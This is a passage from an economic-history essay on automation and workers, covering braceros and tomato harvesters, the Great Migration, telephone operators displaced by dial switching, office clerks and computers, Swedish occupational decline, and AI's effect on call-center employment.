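Wages changed much as this last version predicts. After 1964, they rose no faster in the six states that had depended most on braceros, including California and Texas, than in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. Clemens and colleagues ruled out both the 12 percent and the 3 percent rise. They also found no increase in the number of American seasonal workers in the affected states relative to the others.

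A tomato harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers bought one until the braceros were gone. Its use then spread almost immediately. There was no such jump in Ohio, which the loss of braceros did not affect. Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine, and most of these crops saw large and lasting falls in output in the states that lost braceros. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found that patents rose sharply for the crops that had lost the most workers, especially for labor-intensive tasks. Even so, farm values suggest that owners were worse off.

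Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argued that the data were too poor to detect an effect reliably and called the finding "tentative at best". One possibility was that Mexican workers without permits had replaced the braceros, which would have kept wages flat even without mechanization. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020), in *Comment on Kaestner*, replied that there was no large migration of this kind. Official records in their original study showed that over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years. The evidence on tomatoes also supports their account, though six heavily exposed states are few to support a claim about national policy. The study covers only workers who remained in the United States, so it does not count what the Mexican workers lost when their jobs ended.

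### What migrants gained and lost

Leaving the cotton fields usually paid. In Grove and Heinicke's data, ordinary factory workers earned an average of $1.68 an hour between 1949 and 1964, in 1960 dollars, while farm workers earned $0.74 outside the harvest season. The factory figure combines wages in the cotton states and in the states where most of their migrants went. The gap overstates the typical gain, since migrants risked unemployment and tended to be better educated than those who stayed. William Collins and Marianne Wanamaker addressed the second problem in *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans* (2014), using linked census data to follow Black men from 1910 to 1930. Those who moved had been somewhat better placed beforehand, but that advantage was much too small to explain their gains.

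Pay does not measure the freedom that migrants gained by moving. In Chicago a Black worker could vote and could change employers without a planter's consent. The worker also no longer needed the protection that, in the earlier equation, had made a low wage acceptable. Migrants gave up their homes and often their neighbors, although many communities moved in stages. In Greenville, Mississippi, after the flood, crowds gathered at the railway station on Saturday nights to see who was leaving and say goodbye.

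Migration also raised mortality in old age, according to *The Impact of the Great Migration on Mortality of African Americans* (2015), a study by Dan Black, Seth Sanders, Evan Taylor and Lowell Taylor of Black Americans born in the Deep South in the early twentieth century. Because healthier people may be more likely to move, the economists used the distance from a person's birthplace to a railroad line as an instrument, since people born near the railroad found it easier to leave. They suspected that smoking and drinking, which were easier to afford on a Northern wage, explained the higher mortality. The result applies most directly to people who moved because a railroad was close, and it depends on the assumption that places near the line did not harm health in other ways.

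The migrants' standing in the North is harder to summarize. Segregation in American cities increased as they arrived, and the gap between Black and white unemployment widened. Ellora Derenoncourt's *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) compares Northern cities that received more and fewer Black migrants between 1940 and 1970. In the cities that received more, Black children from poor families now reach a lower income rank as adults. Derenoncourt attributes 27 percent of the present gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the North to the changes that came with the migration, and points to segregation, crime and policing as likely reasons. Because the study compares only Northern cities, it does not show that the children would have done better in the South.

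A migrant could therefore have more money and freedom than a brother who stayed in Mississippi, yet die younger and have a job and neighborhood that ranked near the bottom in his Northern city. Judging the move by any one of these measures would be misleading.

The brother who stayed may have fared badly too. The old cotton belt still had some of the deepest rural poverty in the country when Grove and Heinicke wrote. The federal government had paid for much of the research behind mechanized cotton, but Congress never passed the retraining and relocation aid that some had proposed for displaced farm workers. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners used their power in Congress to block federal welfare programs because they wanted cheap, dependent labor, and that they stopped once machines could do the work. Mechanization probably helped Black Southerners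 gain political rights while it took away many of their jobs.

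## Telephone operators and the dial, 1920 to 1940

Telephone operators in each city lost their work on a known date, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboards, usually at midnight on a Saturday, and connected them to machines. Within minutes, customers were dialing their own calls. Because cities converted at different times, researchers can compare places with and without the machines, and can follow both the operators and the young women who came after them. Economists still argue about how much the machine mattered for cotton pickers, who lost their work over decades in which wages, farm policy and migration were also changing.

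### Work at the switchboard

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard at an exchange, where up to 10,000 customers' lines met. In large cities most local calls passed through two operators, as the economists Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). The first answered the caller, passed on the request, timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. The second rang the person being called. At peak times, the first might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000.

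Telephone companies first hired men and boys as operators. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the first woman operator was hired in Boston in 1878, and companies thought women were more polite, patient and reliable than men, as well as cheaper to employ. By 1910 almost all operators were women, and about nine in ten were white and born in America. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, hired no Black operators until after 1940. A 1946 government report described the usual applicant as a high-school graduate of 18 or a little older who lived with her family, had good hearing and eyesight, wrote legibly, had a pleasing voice and stayed calm with irritable customers.

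In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report that about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators in 1920. Many more had held the job at some point, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators between 1910 and 1940.

Telephone operating ranked near the middle of the jobs open to young women. In the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) used a 1926 survey of employers to estimate median weekly pay of $22.00 for switchboard operators, $20.97 for junior stenographers and $20.50 for experienced typists. Former operators remembered the work as better paid, more challenging and more sociable than a factory job, though hours of rapid switching were a strain. This evidence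 on pay and hiring standards indicates where the job ranked among occupations, but not how the public regarded it.

### Ninety years to finish the job

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. By one account, the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted Strowger's calls. In later versions, each turn of a dial sent an electrical pulse that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. Small independent companies used the system first, especially in rural areas where staffing a switchboard all night was difficult. AT&T ran trials in the early 1900s and found no worthwhile savings. In 1917 its engineers recommended the machines for large cities, expecting them to replace 70 to 80 percent of operators there. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent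 of the telephones in its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T did not convert its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, until 1978.

In their study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the company was slow to adopt the dial at first because the rest of the business depended on operators. Operators timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and gave out information. Callers in large cities asked for exchanges by name, so engineers printed letters beside the numbers on the dial. Companies also had to replace handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and ask regulators to approve new rates.

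In the economists' model, a machine that does its own task more cheaply can still be a bad investment. Suppose mechanical switching saves 10 cents of every dollar of operating cost, but the mismatch with billing and other activities designed for operators adds 15 cents. Automating the switchboard alone then loses money. The company can remove the mismatch by automating the other activities too, but it then has to pay for all the changes together, which is worthwhile only if the machines save enough.

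Market size explains much of the later delay. A network of *Q* customers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 customers and just over a billion for 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises roughly in line with possible connections. If so, a machine that cuts the cost of each connection saves about a hundred times as much in a city with ten times as many customers. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th. The transition took no less time under public ownership. Britain's state-run service opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991.

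AT&T therefore automated mainly because its network was growing. It worried about finding enough qualified operators, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women already had jobs converted to dial sooner. California's tomato growers, by contrast, bought machines after losing their workers.

### Comparing cities before and after

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions by combining an AT&T list of large cities with a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually converted all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had converted. The timing was partly a matter of chance, since managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert. In Massachusetts, Lawrence converted in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939.

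The comparison subtracts the change in cities that kept their switchboards from the change in cities that converted. If the share of young women with jobs rose by two percentage points in both groups, the estimated effect of the dial is zero. Converted cities were larger on average, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. They also checked that young women's employment had not already been changing differently in the cities about to convert.

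The number of young white American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after conversion to dial and did not recover. The number of operators of all ages fell by less, nearly half, because the remaining work on long-distance, information and emergency calls went to more experienced women. White American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 69 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 28 percent in 1940. By then, 40 percent of the industry's operators were married.

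Customers did not obviously gain. Telephone rates usually rose with conversion to dial, because AT&T used the cost of the equipment to justify increases to regulators. Dialing probably saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year.

### Young women who came later

The share of young women with jobs changed by only 0.03 percentage points after conversion, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no significant change in the shares who were in school or married. This is their best-known result, but the employment estimate is imprecise. The number of operator jobs lost equaled 0.66 percent of the total number of young women. A fall in employment of that size is right at the edge of the estimate's 90 percent margin of error, and a fall half as large is well within it. So it is unlikely that none of the lost jobs were replaced, but some may not have been.

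It is clearer what work the next cohorts chose. These figures give the percentage-point change in each occupation's share of working women after conversion. The last row gives the change in the average pay of the occupations those women held.

| | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 (uncertain) | +0.55 |
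| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Average pay of occupations held | −1.9% | −0.2% (uncertain) |

Shares of working women must add up to 100 percent, so when one occupation's share shrank, others had to rise. If young women had moved into the other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, secretarial work would have gained 0.18 percentage points and restaurant work 0.06. Among all women aged 16 to 25, the actual gains were 0.52 and 0.81. The better-paid alternatives were mainly clerical jobs, which went mostly to women in their early twenties. Teenagers were more likely to wait tables, which paid less. Later cohorts thus kept their employment, but the youngest women lost a little occupational rank.

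Why other employers wanted these women is harder to establish. Feigenbaum and Gross would expect young women's wages to fall if jobseekers had simply crowded into the same work. They found no fall, but the wage data are too noisy to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. Young white women's share of workers in the alternative occupations did not rise either, so they probably did not push out other groups. Most of the secretarial growth came in local industries that had not employed secretarial workers before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers had wanted clerical workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. They found no similar pattern for waitresses.

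The blog Conversable Economist, in *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024), drew the conventional conclusion that growth in other jobs is the ultimate answer to automation, but that growth depended on local conditions. In cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after conversion to dial, much as farm workers had trouble leaving farming when no one else was hiring. It also tended to fall in manufacturing cities, where the main employers mostly hired men. Employment recovered elsewhere while offices were hiring rapidly, long before computers began to shrink clerical work's share of employment.

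White American-born women were also unusually well placed to withstand the loss of operator jobs. They could apply for office jobs that employers often closed to Black women, and operator jobs made up only about 2 percent of their employment. A larger loss of jobs, or one that hit people with fewer alternatives, might have been harder to absorb.

### Operators who lost their jobs

The usual way of linking census records loses women who change their surname at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross followed the operators through FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. If Mary Olsen became Mary Hart between two censuses, a descendant who knew about the marriage might have attached both census records to her page.

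Feigenbaum and Gross linked 27,473 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one, a little over one in six of those they looked for. They gave more weight to the kinds of women their method tended to miss, but weighting cannot fully solve the problem. People mostly add their own ancestors to family trees, so women who never had children are probably scarce in the sample, and those women may have been the most likely to make a career of switchboard work.

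The economists also matched about three-quarters of the operators with working women from the same neighborhood by age, race, birthplace, marital status and whether they had children. They then compared how operators fared relative to these neighbors in converted and unconverted cities.

Ten years later, women who had been operators before a conversion were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry, about one-third below the rate otherwise expected. Few moved to other jobs in the industry or to private switchboards in hotels and offices. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain.

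The women who still worked were about 11 percentage points less likely to have the same occupation in the same industry, and about 10 points more likely to have dropped to a lower-paying tier of occupations. In unconverted cities, former operators held occupations that paid about 8 percent more than their neighbors', compared with about 2 percent more in converted cities. These figures use the median pay of women in each occupation in 1940, so they don't include pay cuts women took without changing occupation.

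A 1933 survey shows some of what happened between censuses, which were ten years apart. Ethel Best of the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18, some of them in other cities, and 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops and 8 in offices. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterward. The remaining 27, about a third, had neither been rehired nor found other work.

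Marriage makes these outcomes hard to interpret. Among the unmarried women in the linked sample, including the neighbors, 71 percent married within ten years, and only 41 percent of all the women were still working. Conversion could end the career of an operator who meant to stay, but one who planned to leave at 23 lost little. Conversions had no detectable effect on how many younger operators married. They may have made marriage slightly more likely for single women over 25, though the estimate is weak.

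The census also did not record how women felt about these changes. Its records don't distinguish a woman at home in 1930 who was glad to leave the switchboard from one who had searched for work and given up. There is also no measure of life satisfaction or meaning for those who became secretaries or waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operators formed many of their social ties at work and that losing the job may have broken those ties, but they had no data to test this.

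### How slow adoption protected workers

Nationally, the switch to dial telephones was slow enough for ordinary departures to absorb. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The number fell to 153,000 in 1940, a decline of less than 2 percent a year in a job that up to 40 percent of workers left annually. Growth in calls later raised demand for operators again. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of engineering history, reports that the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s.

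Each city had some warning too, since conversion took two to three years to prepare. If 40 percent of operators left each year and the company replaced none of them, 36 percent would remain after two years and 22 percent after three. Those departures would come close to the whole reduction AT&T expected in large cities. But the company had to answer calls until the night of the switch, so it needed temporary operators. Turnover was probably highest among recent recruits. The delay therefore helped women who would have left anyway and girls who had not yet chosen an occupation more than it helped a 35-year-old operator who intended to stay.

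Because cities converted to dial at different times, a displaced operator could look for switchboard work in a city that had not yet converted. Older operators did become slightly more likely to move away after conversion.

A faster conversion would have put many more women out of work at once. If a dial exchange needed half as many operators as a manual one, converting the rest of the network in 1930 would have removed roughly 70,000 jobs at the start of the Depression. Instead, the number of operators in the industry fell by about 29,000 over the next ten years.

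## Office clerks from the counting house to the computer

Clerical work took in people who no longer had a place in older occupations. Offices hired farm children with high-school diplomas for years, and later many of the young women who might once have become telephone operators became typists and secretaries instead. Clerical work was itself mechanized twice. Typewriters and adding machines arrived while the number of clerks was growing fast, and computers arrived a few decades before clerks' share of employment began to fall.

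### The counting house

In 1870 the US census counted about 82,000 clerical workers, or 0.6 percent of all workers, according to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by the American Marxist writer Harry Braverman. Many of them worked in a counting house, the office where a merchant or manufacturer kept his accounts. A few men copied letters, filled in ledgers and chased debts, often within sight of the owner. Braverman compared the arrangement to a craft, with the bookkeeper as master and the copying clerks and office boys as journeymen and apprentices who learned the business by doing parts of it.

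In *The Blackcoated Worker* (1958), the sociologist David Lockwood divided the British clerk's position into a market situation (pay, security and chances of promotion), a work situation (relations with the employer and other workers) and a status situation (public standing). In the mid-nineteenth century a clerk usually ranked above a manual worker on all three. His job was steadier than a bricklayer's, his employer knew him by name, and he might hope to become a partner.

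But clerks' pay varied widely. Dickens gave Bob Cratchit 15 shillings a week in 1843, less than many skilled craftsmen earned, and the historian Gregory Anderson's *Victorian Clerks* (1976) describes an overcrowded occupation in which many men were poor and afraid of dismissal. The later fall in clerks' standing looks much steeper if we compare later clerks with a bank clerk than with Cratchit.

### Typewriters, women and the pay premium

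Railroads, insurers and large manufacturers needed far more paperwork than a merchant did. An essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024) calls the typists, bookkeepers, inventory clerks and telephone operators who handled it "the information technology of their era". The typewriter went on sale in the 1870s, and practical adding machines followed in the next two decades. These machines made pages and columns of figures cheaper to produce, so companies produced many more of them. Food sales could not grow as much, so machines that raised output per worker reduced employment on farms but not, at first, in offices.

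Women were about one in forty American clerical workers in 1870 and about half by 1930. Employers had long been able to hire women for less than men, so lower wages do not explain the timing. The economic historian Elyce Rotella argued in *From Home to Office* (1981) that machines changed the kind of skill a clerk needed. A counting-house clerk spent years learning one firm's books and customers, and that knowledge was of little use elsewhere. Typing and shorthand were the same in every office, and students could learn them at school before applying for a job. An employer who expected a woman to leave when she married lost little by hiring her, because the firm had not paid for her training.

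The pay premium then shrank. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* (1995), found that ordinary American office workers earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890 and about one and a half times as much by the late 1920s. Office employment rose throughout, so the supply of people able to do the work must have grown even faster than the demand for them. If machines had simply reduced the need for clerks, employment would have fallen along with pay. The obvious reason for the growing supply is the spread of high schools, since a diploma was the usual qualification for an office job. Farm children entering the workforce gained from this, because office work still paid better than the alternatives, but clerks who had started when diplomas were scarce lost part of their advantage over other workers.

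By 1971 the premium was gone. Braverman cited a government survey in which full-time clerical workers had lower median weekly pay than any group of blue-collar workers. According to wage data in *Expertise* (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, the typical American clerical worker earned about 11 percent less per hour than the typical factory production worker in 1980. By 2018 clerical pay had risen by about 16 percent after inflation while production pay had hardly moved, so the two were roughly level. But clerical pay fell further behind the average for all workers, from about 14 percent below it to about a fifth below.

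Part of the long decline in clerks' pay relative to factory workers' came from a change in who did the work. The clerical workforce went from almost entirely male to mostly female at a time when employers paid women less in nearly every occupation. Comparing mostly female clerks with mostly male factory workers therefore partly measures women's lower pay, not just the value of clerical work.

Clerks lost status as well as pay. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *White Collar* (1951) that office workers had drawn their prestige from the managers they worked beside and the firms that employed them. Wearing street clothes to work and having more schooling than factory hands also set them apart. But a typist in a room of a hundred typists did not work beside a manager, and schooling no longer set clerks apart once factory workers' children had diplomas too. Mills called the resulting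 anxiety a status panic. His evidence was mostly interviews, observation and novels, which can suggest how losing rank might feel but are weaker evidence of how many clerks felt it.

### The deskilling debate

Braverman argued that these losses occurred because managers had deliberately taken the skill out of office work. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", first used in factories, separated planning a job from doing it and divided the work into small, timed motions. Braverman reproduced pages from a 1960 guide to clerical time standards that allowed 0.033 minutes, or two seconds, for getting up from a chair. A clerk who had once followed a transaction from order to payment now handled one form all day, and Braverman thought computers would extend this process to the remaining skilled clerical work.

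One objection is that he compared different jobs. The clerk of 1870 did work that companies later divided among managers, accountants and typists, and only the typists were still called clerical workers. The average clerk of 1970 could therefore be less skilled than the average clerk of 1870 even if nobody's job had come to require less skill.

Sandy Stewart, Kenneth Prandy and Robert Blackburn raised another objection in *Social Stratification and Occupations* (1980). They pointed out that many British men who were clerks at 25 were managers at 45, so a low-skilled job could be a brief stage in a middle-class career. Rosemary Crompton and Gareth Jones partly restored Braverman's case in *White-Collar Proletariat* (1984). They studied a bank, an insurance company and a local authority, and found that most of the clerical work required little skill or judgment. They also found that men could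 expect promotion largely because women stayed in the lowest jobs.

Neither side had a good measure of what clerks did in different decades. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, built one from the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000. They found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as workers moving from routine occupations to others. An occupation can therefore keep its name while its work changes a great deal. In Autor and Thompson's data, which start in the late 1970s, the skill content of clerical and administrative work rose faster than in any of the other 11 broad occupational groups, though it started below average and the rise was small. The share of clerical workers with a college degree rose from about 10 percent in 1980 to more than 20 percent in 2018.

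Braverman's forecast about computers was therefore wrong on average, though right about some occupations. His account of the period before 1970 is harder to test. Deskilling and the spread of high schools would explain the fall in the clerical wage premium equally well, but Goldin and Katz have better evidence for the schools.

### The first office computers

Large companies began installing computers in the mid-1950s, mostly for payrolls, billing and insurance records. Early studies of the effect on clerks seem at first to conflict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 20 offices for *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (1960) and found that employers laid off almost no one in the affected departments. Companies moved staff to other work and left posts empty when people resigned. The sociologist Ida Hoos, who studied employers around San Francisco for *Automation in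 the Office* (1961), estimated that computers eliminated five office jobs for every one they created.

Both could be right, because young women left clerical jobs so often that a department could lose a third of its posts in a couple of years without dismissing anyone. The incumbents kept their jobs, and the people who would otherwise have been hired lost out, though not by much while offices were expanding elsewhere. Some incumbents fared better than others, since the new jobs operating and programming the machines went mostly to younger workers, and older clerks tended to stay in the same grade.

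Typists lost their occupation later, when the word processor and then the personal computer let the people who had dictated letters write their own. Managers and professionals, rather than machines, took over much of the typing as part of their own jobs. In the US government's occupational handbooks, the number of typists fell sharply between 1984 and 2016, while the number of secretaries, who also kept diaries, met visitors and dealt with problems, rose. Other official counts show the number of secretaries falling too, but mainly after 2000.

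### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers had different effects on jobs that looked equally easy to automate. Autor and Thompson begin their explanation with two occupations. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks examined stock, kept records of it and worked out prices. Both followed explicit rules for much of the day, and software took over much of this work because programmers could write those rules into code.

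The figures below show what happened to the two occupations in the United States. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

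Inventory clerks had the higher pay in 1980. By 2018 accounting clerks earned almost half as much again as inventory clerks.

Autor and Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker must do every task in it that a machine does not. They also assume that tasks can be ranked by difficulty, so that someone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones, but not the other way round. The effect of automation on pay then depends on which tasks it removes.

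Software automated basic bookkeeping, the easier part of the accounting clerk's job. Clerks then spent more of their time finding the causes of discrepancies and deciding how to treat unusual payments, which takes training. Fewer people could do this work, so clerks' pay rose and employers became more selective.

Routine record-keeping and pricing had been the hard part of an inventory clerk's job. Once scanners and software did them, clerks were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Nearly anyone could now do the job, so many more people entered it and pay fell.

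Autor and Thompson's explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks has a weak step. Removing easy tasks does not make the remaining ones harder, so everyone who was qualified before should still be qualified. Fewer people would suit the job only if some clerks had been good at filing but merely passable at solving problems, and could not solve problems all day. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall. If software lets each clerk handle twice as many accounts, and companies do not want many more accounts handled, they need fewer clerks. Their model rules this out by assuming that customers buy a lot more when the price falls.

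The pay figures also cover different people at the start and end of the period. Suppose an office has four clerks on $10 an hour and six on $16, for an average of $13.60. If software replaces the four lower-paid clerks, the average rises by 18 percent to $16, though nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from true raises across all occupations, but their data were not precise enough. Accounting clerks may also have shared in a wider rise in women's pay, since most of them were women and the average pay of all American working women rose by about 40 percent over the same years.

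Two occupations are too few to test the idea, so Autor and Thompson examined 303. They compared government descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks that were worded differently but meant the same thing. This showed which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for instance, had stopped punching cards and started typing file numbers into a computer. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise a task required by the rarity of the words in its description, reasoning that writers use a term like "conduit" only when plain words will not do.

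Pay rose about 18 percent more in occupations whose expertise rose by one standard deviation than in occupations where it did not change. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade also predicted about 5 percent fewer jobs. Occupations that lost tasks, whether easy or hard, tended to lose jobs too. These patterns support the theory, but they are weak. The change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. The measure is also crude, and it gives managers low scores because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

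Four occupations fit the theory badly, among them telephone operators and operators of office machines. Employment in these occupations collapsed, although the model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. Autor and Thompson also dropped typists from part of the analysis, because they had classified all of a typist's tasks as routine, which left no remaining work whose expertise they could calculate. The theory thus predicts what happens to workers when machines take over part of their job, but not where workers go when machines take over all of it.

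One occupation can also move in both directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first removed most of the judgment from the work and the company hired very large numbers of people to do what was left. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots. The jobs that remain may be more technical and better paid, but few of them are likely to go to the people who lost the others. Autor and Thompson note that new expertise usually benefits different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete.

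### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Sweden's records follow its whole population over many years, so they can show what happened to workers already in declining occupations. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) tracked the earnings of everyone who was aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985, following them until 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States later fell by at least a quarter. Using American figures helped to avoid circularity, since Swedish employment might have fallen because of Swedish workers' own choices. About 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in such occupations in 1985, including typists, data-entry workers and office telephone operators, along with factory workers such as fitters and seamstresses.

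People in these occupations already differed from other workers. They had less schooling, for example, and the men had scored lower on the army's tests for conscripts. Edin and colleagues therefore compared people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. This largely removed the differences in test scores and in parents' education and income.

Over the 28 years, workers who started in a declining occupation earned about 5 percent less in total than similar workers in other occupations and spent about six fewer months employed. When the comparison was also limited to similar occupations and industries, the losses were about 2 percent of earnings and two months of employment. This narrower comparison is more convincing but less informative, because the occupations it compares differ less in how far they declined.

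Only 29 percent of the whole group still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013. Starting in a declining occupation lowered the chance of staying in it by 11 percentage points, or by 4.5 in the tighter comparison. Most people had 28 years to change occupation, and many would have done so anyway. The losses built up slowly and were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, as they had been for young women in American cities that adopted dial telephones just before the Depression.

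Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation fared much worse than the average, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple economic model in which workers can change occupations freely predicts the opposite. A poor typist could probably earn about the same working as a cashier, while an excellent typist is unlikely to be an equally excellent cashier and so has more to lose. Edin and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of changing occupations. More capable workers find new jobs quickly, while less capable ones spend longer out of work or wait until their employer dismisses them. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost employment, and retraining for a little under a tenth.

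These losses are mild compared with those found in other studies after mass layoffs, perhaps partly because Sweden had strong unions, spent heavily on retraining, and had rising pay throughout the economy. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precise data. The age of the sample probably matters more. A 30-year-old whose occupation shrinks over the next three decades has time to adjust, and the researchers found that middle-aged workers in declining occupations retired slightly earlier than others. The results are also weak evidence about a decline that happens within five years.

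### Call centers

Call centers are today's closest equivalent to the telephone exchange of 1920. They employ large numbers of young people, many of them women, in routine work that machines have recently become able to do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

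The timing suggests that AI is part of the cause but does not prove it. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when more customers shopped and banked from home. Employers do intend to use AI to cut costs. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other measures, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has suggested that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

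Revelio Labs also traced where people went when they left call centers in middle-income countries. Only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs reached technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product) or software and data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher than before. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. American telephone operators who kept working after dial telephones arrived fared similarly. But Revelio's figures cover everyone who moved, including those who left by choice, and a fair test would compare them with people who left before 2023.

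Outsourcing employment has grown, however, in two of the main outsourcing countries. In the Philippines, the contact center and business process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the industry's own figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) quotes the industry association, which put the increase at 4 percent and credited AI with helping. South Africa's outsourcing sector added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018, according to Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026).

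Growth in Manila is compatible with a worldwide decline. Suppose an American company replaces 100 agents in Ohio with a chatbot and 40 agents in the Philippines. Philippine employment rises by 40 and world employment falls by 60. Farm counties that mechanized early may have kept their workers in the same way. The sources also count different things, since the Philippine total includes back-office work. That total comes from an association with an interest in good news. The sources are harder to reconcile on middle-income countries as a group, where Revelio Labs found no growth.

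Even the Philippine figures show some weakness. The industry had hoped to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year. It has since cut its best-case target to 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) noted in July that job growth was slowing even as revenue from exported services rose. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, sees the lower target partly as a correction of ambitious expectations, and thinks American proposals to discourage companies from sending call center work abroad could also be holding back hiring. Punongbayan adds that AI can displace workers even while total employment rises, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

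The effect on pay should depend on which part of the agent's job AI takes over. A study that Punongbayan cites found that AI assistance raised the number of customer problems support workers solved per hour by 15 percent, and that the least experienced gained most. If software supplies the answers that experienced agents used to know from memory, call center work will become more like the inventory clerk's, open to more people and worse paid. It will become more like the accounting clerk's, with better pay for fewer people, if chatbots handle the simple calls and pass the difficult ones to agents.

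Under the second outcome, beginners would have trouble getting hired, since recruits learn the work on simple calls. Punongbayan proposes paid apprenticeships for this reason. A decline of 5.3 percent over two and a half years is also small next to the number of people who quit call centers in that time, so employers could have achieved all of it by hiring less. The people this would hurt are hard to count because they never held the jobs. According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs, the office jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries are often the ones that give women and young people their first steady work.

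## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the record of working hours

The farm children who became clerks exchanged one full-time job for another. People could instead have used the new machines to work much less. The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected them to, and nearly a century of records shows how far he was right.

### What Keynes predicted

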